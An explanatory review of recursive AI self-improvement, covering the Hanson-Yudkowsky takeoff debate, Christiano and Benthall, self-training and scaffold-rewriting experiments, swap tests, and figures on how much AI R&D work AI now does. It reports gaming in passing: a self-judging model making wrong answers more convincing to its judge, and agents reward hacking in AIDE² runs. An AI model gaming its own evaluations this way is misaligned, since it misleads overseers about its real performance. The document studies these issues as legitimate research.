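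Robin Hanson thinks futurists tend to forget how much people depend on one another. His *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) puts the idea of a "local singularity", in which one small group's technology races ahead of everyone else's, in the same class as self-sufficient space colonies. He argued that people grew rich through a worldwide division of labor and are unlikely to give it up soon.

The feedback from a single product is usually weak. In Grace's Google example from *Superintelligence 6*, employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, so making search 10 percent faster saves only about 0.05 percent of their working time. A second 10 percent improvement saves 0.045 percent, because there is less search time left to cut. Even an instant search engine would save only the original 0.5 percent.

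The loop would matter only if the product did far more of the work that goes into the next version. Improving it would also have to add useful effort, since shortening an already short task gains little. An AI that does research could meet both conditions. If it supplies half of a project's effort, making it 10 percent more productive raises the total by 5 percent, a hundred times the effect of the faster search engine. Its share of the effort also rises from 50 to 52 percent, so the next 10 percent improvement adds slightly more to the total. This assumes that the other half of the work doesn't slow the AI down.

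To outweigh the rest of the world's work, a project must also keep its gains to itself. Google, for example, lets everyone use its search engine, so engineers at rival companies save time too.

### Engelbart's tools

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions on their shared blog. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. UberTool sells very little and uses each improvement to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to keep its tools mostly to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools help make other tools throughout the economy, but he thought bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

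The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving hard problems, including building better computer tools. He described this as "a way of life" rather than "isolated clever tricks" (quoted in Nielsen 2015), so his plan was closer to the imagined Google that organizes its employees' thoughts than to a faster search engine. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

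These inventions eventually spread around the world, but they gave Engelbart's group no lasting lead. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that it would have done much better even if Engelbart had traveled forward in time to see modern software. He argued that to be effective, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

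This is only one case, and the loss of funding makes it hard to interpret. But Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of the world, for reasons that fit Grace's arithmetic. A word processor makes typing and editing easier, but they are a small part of having good ideas. If a group creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 percent.

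### Why Yudkowsky expected AI to be different

Yudkowsky thought an AI could avoid Engelbart's problem because it could improve the thing that does the thinking. He illustrated this with Intel, at a time when computing power was doubling about every 18 months. He guessed that the doubling time might rise to 19 months if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and fall to 17 if they had computers from ten years in the future. Hanson noted that a chip expert, Jed Harris, seemed to disagree. Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Chips from six doublings ahead would let them work $2^6 = 64$ times as fast, and progress would speed up by the same factor.

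Yudkowsky said this example was not a realistic forecast. It is also weak evidence about whether one project could outweigh the world, because he had to put the rest of humanity on the chips too, including Intel's customers and investors, which leaves no outside world for Intel to compete with. The example shows how strong a loop becomes when it includes all the work, but Hanson doubted that a single company could ever include so much of it.

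Yudkowsky based his case for a single system on the claim that AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form a concept of it in what amounted to a different language. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so its improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would stay inside it.

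Hanson replied that companies selling software try much harder than academic researchers to follow common standards and reuse one another's work. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many smaller parts that make it useful. If most progress came from content and developers shared it, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A lone project would need a long series of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness would make it a million times better, but Hanson thought this was still "nowhere near enough" to take over the world. He put the required gain at more than twenty orders of magnitude.

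Yudkowsky thought much less might be enough. He suggested that people would work for some years to bring an AI to a critical point, and that a further gain of two to six orders of magnitude would then give it advanced nanotechnology. Neither his estimate nor Hanson's came from data, and the two probably aren't comparable. Hanson's million-fold gain is six orders of magnitude, the top of Yudkowsky's range, but Hanson meant something like total economic output.

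Developments since 2008 have contradicted parts of both positions. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Language models have acquired most of their knowledge from raw text. However, that text contains a vast amount of accumulated human knowledge, which Hanson had said AI would need.

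Yudkowsky was right to doubt that AIs would remain narrow specialists, but he underestimated how much developers would share. Developers now download trained models and build on them, or train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Most language models also use variants of the same design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. He had allowed for sharing among AIs with a common design, but only as an exception.

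A project could try to keep its gains by cutting itself off from the rest of the world. Grace compares two projects that start at a tenth of the world's size and initially grow at the same speed. The one that supplies all its own inputs takes off much sooner than the one that gets most of its inputs from the world. But if inputs are proportional to size, the self-sufficient project has 0.1 units and the other has 1.1, so it must get eleven times as much progress from each unit to match the other's starting speed. A project that gives up outside help immediately raises the share of inputs it supplies itself, but will usually slow down.

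Hanson did expect faster growth. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that the world economy will probably go through a transition in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the acceleration would happen inside one project or across the economy.

### A gradual rise in the system's share

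Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later gave another reason to expect the acceleration to be widespread. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before the best one. AI that is moderately good at AI research should therefore come before AI that is excellent at it. The moderately good systems would already be doing part of the research and speeding it up, so AI's share of the effort would climb gradually.

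This also makes it harder for one project to outweigh everyone else. By the time a company had an AI that was excellent at research, its rivals would probably have AIs that were good at it, and the outside effort the company had to exceed would include the work of those AIs. Yudkowsky's scenario is easier to imagine if the leading AI appears in a world where only people do research.

According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but it could be quick by Bostrom's standards. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

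In a later discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what happens when AI takes over from human researchers. Christiano proposed measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human input, and expected this ability to improve continuously. He argued that when AI takes over, it should therefore improve itself at about the same pace as people had been improving it, because if it could do the work much faster, it would have taken over earlier. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change at some level of ability, as he thought had happened when humans evolved from earlier hominids.

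Christiano's argument gives a reason to think a sudden jump at crossover is less likely, but it doesn't establish how fast AI's share of the work rises. Suppose AI starts by contributing an eighth as much as people do, and its contribution doubles six times while theirs stays fixed. It then contributes eight times as much as they do, and its share has risen from 11 to 89 percent. This takes six years if each doubling takes a year, or six months if each takes a month, and both are gradual in Christiano's sense.

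An AI's share of the research could also jump even if its ability improved smoothly. An AI might be able to do every part of a research project except choosing which experiments to run. If people made those choices slowly, better coding would speed up the project very little, but a modest improvement in the AI's judgment could let it take over the choices and put all its other abilities to full use at once. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger when applied to an AI's ability than to its contribution to research. It works best when a slightly worse AI is only slightly less useful.

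### Benthall's objection from data and hardware

Christiano and Hanson both allowed that AI might eventually drive its own progress. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that a system can do little to improve itself without outside resources, so recalcitrance would rise too much for an intelligence explosion. Benthall began with a simple change to Bostrom's equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

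The numerator is optimization power, the sum of the system's own effort, $\alpha_o I$, and a constant outside effort, $\beta_o$. The denominator is recalcitrance, which now also rises with intelligence. As $I$ becomes very large, the system gains a nearly constant $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$ points a year. Growth is therefore linear, and the percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

Whether this rules out a dramatic rise depends on the numbers. In the earlier example with 9 units of outside effort, recalcitrance stayed at 10 and the system reached crossover after 5.9 years. If recalcitrance is instead $9.9 + 0.1I$, it still starts at 10, and crossover comes after 6.1 years. The system becomes a hundred times as capable after 31 years and a thousand times as capable after 141, compared with 24 and 46 years when recalcitrance is constant. Benthall's model eventually leads to linear growth, but the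 system can pass crossover and become far more capable before the difference from constant recalcitrance is large.

Benthall's main argument is about prediction, which a system needs for almost any goal. In the model, a system starts with prior beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them as it receives data. It can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better prior beliefs, or getting better data. Accuracy cannot go beyond a perfect calculation, and hardware limits speed. The system cannot choose better prior beliefs without learning from data. That leaves hardware and data as ways to improve further, and Benthall pointed out that both depend on the system's surroundings.

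The limits on calculation are real, but a system could be very far from them. Exact calculations of this kind are far too slow for most complicated problems, so practical systems use approximations, and researchers keep finding better ones. The 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 suggests there was much room for improvement in 2019. Researchers also improve the assumptions built into a model's design by testing many designs and keeping the ones that work. Benthall could count this as learning from data, but an AI could run many of the tests itself.

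The argument about data is stronger, though it applies better to some subjects than to others. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, because the rules determine who has won. A computer can also check a mathematical proof or run a program to see whether it works. But an AI can't find out whether a drug is safe by reasoning alone, and even in AI research, testing whether a new training method works at large scale requires chips.

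Benthall is therefore probably right that a sealed-off system would eventually stall. Bostrom's argument doesn't require the system to be sealed off, since he expected it to gain from more hardware and from reading human writing. A system that depends on outside resources may improve very quickly while they are plentiful, but the outside world would then supply much of the effort, and the system might never pass crossover. Benthall's objection is stronger against the claim that a system could supply most of its own optimization power than against the claim that its progress could speed up.

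### Where the system ends

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom often wrote about AI as a single system or project. It is now less clear what counts as the system. An AI company runs many copies of several models, and may use one model to write training tasks for another and a third to grade the answers. The next model will usually have a separate set of weights from the models that helped make it. Bostrom counted designing a successor as self-improvement, but didn't say which of a company's models belong to the system.

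Whether crossover has happened can depend on this choice. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that 100 units of effort go into improving a company's AI in one year. The company's newest model supplies 25 of them, its other AI systems 15, and its staff 20. AI at other organizations supplies 15, and people there supply the remaining 25.

| What counts as the system | Effort included in the total | Own share | Past crossover? |
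|---|---|---:|---|
| The newest model | All 100 units | 25% | No |
| All the company's AI | All 100 units | 40% | No |
| All the company's AI | The company's own 60 units | 67% | Yes |
| All AI everywhere | All 100 units | 55% | Yes |

Counting the staff as part of the system would raise the company's share of the full total to 60 percent. But a company with no AI could then pass crossover if its employees did most of the work on its product, which is clearly not what Bostrom meant.

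The outside effort is hard to count because AI companies depend on many other organizations. Most AI companies train their models on chips that other firms design. Google designs its own chips but relies on outside manufacturers to make them, and those manufacturers buy specialized machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands. Investors pay for much of the computing power, and the training data includes writing by millions of people and answers that AI companies pay experts to produce.

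Bostrom's condition for crossover includes outside work that reaches the system. A chip designer's work should therefore count if it makes training cheaper, even if the designer has no connection with the AI company. Money is harder to classify because it pays for effort both inside and outside the company. Old books and web pages were written before the project began, so it may be better to treat them as a resource that lowers recalcitrance than as part of this year's optimization power. These choices could easily determine whether a company counts as past crossover.

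The best place to draw the system's boundary depends on the question. For the overall speed of AI progress, it makes sense to count all AI together, because improvements at one company can help others. Yudkowsky considered a world in which AIs traded so many improvements that none supplied most of its own. He thought people would still fall behind, since nobody could install the same improvements in a human brain. In such a world, AI as a whole could pass crossover even though no single AI had.

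To judge whether one company could pull away from its rivals, it is useful to compare the work done by that company's AI with all the work done outside the company. An increase in AI's overall share of the work wouldn't give any one company an advantage if every company benefited equally. A company can most easily measure its own internal work, but that leaves out the rest of the world's. Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent for code written by Claude covers only code added to Anthropic's own codebase, so it excludes the work of the engineers who designed the chips Claude runs on.

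## By what routes can an AI system improve itself, and do the gains compound?

Most systems that improve themselves follow the same cycle. An AI proposes a change, tests the changed version, and keeps the change if the result is better. The next round starts from the version it kept. The overview *Self-Improving AI* describes a small example called autoresearch, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An AI agent edits one file of code for training a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. It tries about a dozen edits an hour. In two days it found around 20 that helped, and all of them also worked on a larger model.

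But the agent that makes these edits never improves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore examines whether a change the system keeps affects how it produces the next one, as Bostrom's argument requires. Researchers have tried four main routes: training a model on its own output, rewriting its scaffold, searching for better algorithms and chip-level code, and having one model run the training of another.

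### Training on its own answers

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, began with a neural network that chose moves almost at random. During each game, a search program used the network to look ahead and usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone. DeepMind trained the network to pick those moves without searching and to predict the winner. This made the next search stronger, so the next games were better training material.

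AlphaZero produced all of its own training games, but people designed its learning algorithm. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this algorithm stayed fixed throughout. Getting better at chess doesn't help a program find a better way to learn chess.

The usual method for a language model is to sample several answers to each question, pick the best, and train the model to give answers like those. For some questions, the answers can be checked automatically by running a program or verifying a proof. Otherwise the model has to judge its own answers, which can work because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one.

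That advantage shrinks as training goes on. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the process with two quantities. $U_s$ is the model's uncertainty about the answers it gives straight away, and $U_v$ is its uncertainty about the answers it selects after checking several. Lower is better for both. The gap between them, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives all the progress. In a slightly simplified form, which leaves out a constant for a gap that never quite closes, the equations are

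$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha G, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta G, \qquad G(t) = G_0\,e^{-(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

The model assumes that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, meaning that answering improves faster than checking. The gap between the two therefore shrinks exponentially, and improvement slows as the gap shrinks.

Suppose uncertainty starts at 1.0 for answering and 0.6 for checking, and answering improves twice as fast as checking. By the time the gap has halved, uncertainty has fallen by 0.4 for answering and 0.2 for checking. Over the next two periods of the same length, answering improves by only 0.2 and then 0.1, and both eventually level off at 0.2. If checking did not improve at all, answering would stop at 0.6. Better checking therefore lets answering improve further, but the gains still level off unless checking improves as fast as answering.

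Sun and colleagues trained several language models this way on math problems and found that their progress did follow exponential curves toward a limit. The mathematical model is less convincing about where that limit lies. Taken literally, its equations imply that if two language models check answers equally well, the one that starts out worse at answering will finish better. It also measures ability by uncertainty, but a language model can be certain of a wrong answer.

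Outside help can widen the gap again. When Sun and colleagues let a different model do a limited amount of the checking, final performance improved, and the timing of the help during training made little difference. In Bostrom's terms this help is outside effort, so a loop that relies on it to keep going may be no closer to crossover.

### When the judge is wrong

A model that judges its own answers can also raise its score without getting better at anything. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, showed this with open Qwen3 models and a standard set of school math problems. The model wrote answers and judged them without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou separately recorded which answers were correct but never used that record in training.

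The share of answers that the model judging them accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing to the judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate did not rise in this way and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the problem came from the judge rather than the training method.

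Making the judge write down its own answer before considering the one under review cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72 percent to about 1 percent. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Models from other developers accepted many of the same mistakes, and a panel of three judges that all had to agree still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the more often a model is right, the less it can overrate its own answers. When a Qwen3 model could reason in writing and got 84 percent of answers right, training opened a gap of only about nine percentage points. The danger is therefore greatest on problems a model mostly gets wrong, which are also where self-improvement would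 be most useful.

### Rewriting the scaffold

An agent can also improve without any change to the language model inside it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia introduced in 2025, starts with a single coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Successful versions join the archive, and later rounds can start from any of them, not just the best.

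Sakana AI reports a gain of 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, from 20 to 50 percent according to *Self-Improving AI*. An agent's scaffold is a program, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself. But Zhang and colleagues explain that a procedure written by people uses the test results to determine what the agent works on next, and the agent can't change that procedure.

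AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve some code, for example by training a more accurate model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold and keeps the new version if it does better across a set of such tasks. The research agent never sees the data used to score it for this comparison, which makes the score harder to game.

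One run lasted eight days without human involvement. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Some of the accepted changes dealt with familiar engineering problems. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one kept several approaches going at once. The final agent also stopped including its full history in every prompt, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the test.

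Seven accepted rewrites may sound like strong evidence of progress, but a loop can accept several changes through luck alone. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when none of the proposals is any better than the original and their scores differ only because of random noise. The $i$-th score to come in is the highest so far with probability $1/i$, so with 99 proposals the expected number of acceptances is

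$$\sum_{i=2}^{100} \frac{1}{i} \approx 4.2$$

Even with no real improvement, the best score would also end up about 2.5 standard deviations above the first. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3. The comparison is rough, since some rewrites crashed and others were probably worse than the original, but it means that the number of acceptances alone is almost no evidence of real improvement.

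The better evidence comes from tests that weren't used to choose the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on four of these tests, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks. Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, where an agent raises its measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for the human-engineered agent. There were only 38 cases, so the gap between 32 and 39 percent is about three cases.

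Gains usually shrink on new tests. Chen and colleagues give the example of the Mendel Gödel Machine, another coding agent that rewrites itself. Its accuracy rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on the problems it evolved on. On two sets of problems it had not used, accuracy rose by 10.0 and 13.3 percentage points, less than a third as much.

### Better algorithms and faster chip code

An AI can also search for better ways to build models in general. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test determines which versions are kept. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists faster methods of matrix multiplication and improvements to chip circuits among AlphaEvolve's results. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model, so faster methods can in turn speed up AI development.

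*ASI-Evolve* (2026) covers more of the research process. Its system reads earlier work, designs an experiment, runs it, analyzes the result, then starts again. In one project it searched for better model architectures, the designs that determine how a network processes text. Over 1,773 rounds it produced 1,350 candidates, of which 105 beat DeltaNet, a design by human researchers. The best beat it by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from a recent human improvement. In another project it developed methods for cleaning training data, which raised average benchmark scores by about four points.

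Roughly one candidate in thirteen beat the human design, so the search depended on reliable tests that used little compute to discard the rest. The results would help the system itself only after someone used them to train a new model and put that model in charge of the search. That step takes far more compute than testing a small candidate, and people usually decide when to take it.

Faster chip code can reach the system sooner because a company can replace kernels, the small programs that run a model on chips, without retraining anything. The developer's blog post *GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack* (2026) relays OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve its models, and that this cut serving costs by 20 percent.

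A cut of that size lets a company run 25 percent more copies of the model for the same money. In the hypothetical research group described at the start, the extra copies would have raised total effort by 2.5 percent when AI supplied a tenth of the work, and by 19 percent when it supplied three-quarters, if they were as useful as the existing ones. In both cases the gain happens once, and getting another requires finding something else to speed up.

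### One model training another

After a language model learns to predict text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and to strengthen particular skills. In July 2026 OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol doing this for a smaller model called Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short, rather vague prompt. Sol had to find suitable training settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it ran properly.

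Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed because OpenAI had used them to post-train Sol, so the job was to adapt them to a smaller model. Liu estimated that this work would otherwise have taken two senior researchers about two more weeks, and called it "still a huge deal." It seems to count as substantial engineering, but the research that produced the recipe had come earlier.

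The demonstration also didn't complete a turn of the loop, because Luna is weaker than the model that trained it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores on an internal index of AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems and improving another model. Sol scored 57.9 percent and Luna 41.9, almost the same as the older GPT-5.5 at 41.7. The next round would probably go worse if Luna took over. The 16-point rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol could make the loop recursive, but people did much of the work behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

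*RSIGym* (2026) tested the same skill in October with six AI agents. Each could spend up to $500 per run to improve an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on one of five benchmarks. The model improved in 29 of the 30 combinations of agent and benchmark. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, achieved 97 percent of the available improvement on a set of competition math problems, but 18 percent on Terminal-Bench, which consists of long command-line tasks.

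Doubling the budget gave mixed results when two of the agents repeated two benchmarks. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 also did slightly worse than Opus 5, although that difference could be chance. Current models can clearly improve other models, but these results give little sign that the improvement grows steadily with the agent's capability or budget.

### Does the improver get better?

Gains compound only if each improvement makes the next one easier to produce. Scores alone aren't enough to establish this, because recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, also changes as the system improves. Chen and colleagues report that ECG-RSI, a loop that revises its own data for training a model to read electrocardiograms, added 13.07 points on outside tests in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third. The improver may have got worse, or it may have got better while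 the remaining errors became much harder to fix.

A swap test can separate the improver's ability from recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. Researchers make two identical copies of a starting system. An earlier version of the improver works on one copy and a later version works on the other, with the same budget, and a separate test measures both results. Because the copies start out identical, their recalcitrance is the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the improvers.

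Few researchers have run this test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, up to October 17, 2026, in which researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 26 of them, the researchers claimed to have produced a better improver. Of those 26, 23 included a related comparison, and the results were nearly always favorable. Only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. The table shows those four and AIDE², whose developers ran a similar test but did not claim a better improver.

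| System | Improvers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | A program that improves code, before and after it improved itself | Better with GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | The original and an updated improver | The updated one added 7.2 points, the original 4.9 |
| Sivia | The initial and a trained procedure for revising an agent's skills | The trained one did better |
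| MASS | The first and second generation of a model that redesigns workflows | The second did better |
| AIDE² | A human-engineered and an AI-improved research agent | 0.782 against 0.780, inconclusive |

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its system has three levels: the innermost loop changes the target system, the next changes the tools that propose those changes, and the outermost changes the policy that decides when to use each tool. From the same starting point, the updated improver produced about one and a half times as much improvement as the original. The MASS result is weaker than it looks in the table. A single model served as agent, evaluator and optimizer, and the gains appeared when AI judges did the grading but not on two benchmarks that a computer could check.

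The AIDE² test matters because it involved real AI research tasks and a strong opponent. AI did nearly all the work of the eight-day run, so by a narrow count the project was past crossover, but Weco's engineers had built the agent in the outer loop, and it stayed the same throughout. For what they call the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues therefore moved a version of the agent from halfway through the run into the outer loop. That version and the human-engineered agent each had three 50-step attempts at improving the same starting agent.

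The two agents finished with almost the same score. The AI-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-engineered one after about 40, so the AI-improved agent might have been faster at making improvements, but the researchers considered three attempts each too few to tell. The result suggests that getting better at research tasks doesn't automatically make an agent much better at improving research agents, even though the two jobs look similar.

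Some comparisons come close to a swap test. *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept its improver fixed during each search and trained it on the results afterward. The updated improver beat the original from the same starting point, but Chen and colleagues found no clear statement that the budgets were equal. Seven other studies compared a full run in which the improver could change with one in which it could not. This measures whether letting the improver change is worthwhile, but it doesn't isolate the improver's skill, because the two runs soon have different systems to improve.

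Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test of whether a better improver would still be better in a new field. Their system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the improvement procedure itself editable. They developed improvers on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then used them to build agents that grade solutions to Olympiad math problems. The improvers worked well in the new field, but Chen and colleagues did not accept this as a swap test because the agent that does the tasks was transferred too. In the November 3, 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report a further comparison in which the improver accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Some of the changes it had made to itself were general, such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance.

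Even a clean swap test covers only one step, so it can't show whether the gains compound. If every new improver outdid the last by as much as MetaRSI's did, the gain from a fixed starting point would grow by almost half each time. But if the first update had used up the easy changes, later improvers would do no better than the second. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore reserves the term recursive improvement for a chain of generations in which each makes a further improvement easier to produce than the one before it did. Reaching the same fixed level more easily doesn't count. A full accounting would also include the resources used to produce each new improver, which aren't counted when a test only equalizes the budget during the test itself.

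The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (not the survey of 1,250 papers with the same main title) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It finds no proof yet of "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement." Newer work has not changed this conclusion much. The November survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents in virtual and physical worlds, finds that few systems change the process that produces their next improvement. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

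These verdicts reflect a lack of evidence, which is partly due to cost. Each attempt in a swap test is a complete run of the loop, and Srikanth and colleagues called a conclusive version of their test prohibitively expensive. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, 66 reported a single run or did not state the number of runs. Some of these systems could have a modest compounding effect that no one has been able to detect.

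## How much of the work of improving AI do AI systems do now?

Most experiments with self-improving agents run without human involvement, so it is clear what the AI did. Inside an AI company, people and AI systems work on the same projects, so it is harder to tell how much each contributed. The AI's share of the effort can be measured by the tasks it does, by the money the company spends on it, or by the progress the company would lose without it. These measures can differ widely even for a single project.

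### Three measures of one project

Suppose a project has five steps, and each takes a person one day. The company hands four of the steps to an AI that does each one in a tenth of a day. The project now takes 1.4 days instead of 5, so it runs 3.6 times faster. It can never run more than five times faster, because the last step still takes a person a whole day. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a fraction $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times faster, then

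$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

which here gives $1/(0.2 + 0.08) = 3.6$.

The AI does 80 percent of the work, counted by steps. Without the AI, the project would run 72 percent slower. Without the person, it would never finish, a loss of 100 percent. The two losses add up to 172 percent because much of the progress depends on both the AI and the person, so it is counted twice. Cotra's farmers and tractors overlap in the same way. So a company that would lose more than half its progress without AI has not necessarily passed crossover, because it might lose even more without its people.

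The spending measure depends on a standard result in economics. If an extra dollar buys more progress when the company spends it on AI than when it spends it on people, the company should move money from people to AI until the difference disappears. Write $Y$ for the rate of progress, $x$ for the amount of some input and $c$ for its price. At the best split, extra progress per dollar is the same number, $\lambda$, for every input:

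$$\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x} = \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{elasticity} = \frac{x}{Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x} = \frac{\lambda}{Y}\,c\,x$$

Since $cx$ is the money spent on the input, the input's elasticity is proportional to its share of the budget. The elasticity equals that share if increasing every input by one percent increases progress by one percent.

In the example, the AI's steps take 0.4 of the 1.4 days, or 29 percent, so making the AI 1 percent faster speeds up the project by about 0.29 percent. If the company has spent its money well, AI accounts for 29 percent of the budget. If AI accounts for only 9 percent, moving one percent of the budget from people to AI would make the project about 2 percent faster, provided that twice the money buys twice the speed.

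| Measure | AI | Person | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps done | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Spending, if the company spends well | 29% | 71% | 100% |
| Progress lost without them | 72% | 100% | 172% |

The AI has passed crossover by the first measure but not by the other two. Of the three measures, spending is the closest to Bostrom's argument because it tracks the AI's elasticity, which can fall as the AI improves. At a hundred times human speed, the AI would still do 80 percent of the steps, but those steps would take only 4 percent of the time, and improving it further would hardly matter.

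### Code, hours and completed tasks

AI companies mostly publish figures about tasks, and some are very general. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes OpenAI as saying it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google as saying it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. These statements describe how widely employees use AI, not how much of the work it does.

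Anthropic and two OpenAI posts provide more specific figures. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the success rates from the November post.

| Company | What the figure counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---:|---:|
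| Anthropic | Lines of production code that Claude wrote | A few percent, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agents' share of the research organization's working hours | Under 50%, before June 2026 | 76%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
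| OpenAI | Four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed without help | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |

Anthropic considers its figure for code conservative. Its tracking misses some of Claude's code, and some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude were generated automatically, not written by people. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

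But AI can write a large share of the code without replacing much human work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 640 of those, at most 100 could replace lines the engineer used to write, and at least 540 would be extra. How much the extra lines add to progress depends on what they do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

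The figure for hours has a similar weakness. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, so agents accounted for 76 percent of the total hours. Hours don't measure optimization power, because an hour in which an agent repeats a failed search counts as much as an hour in which a researcher picks the right experiment.

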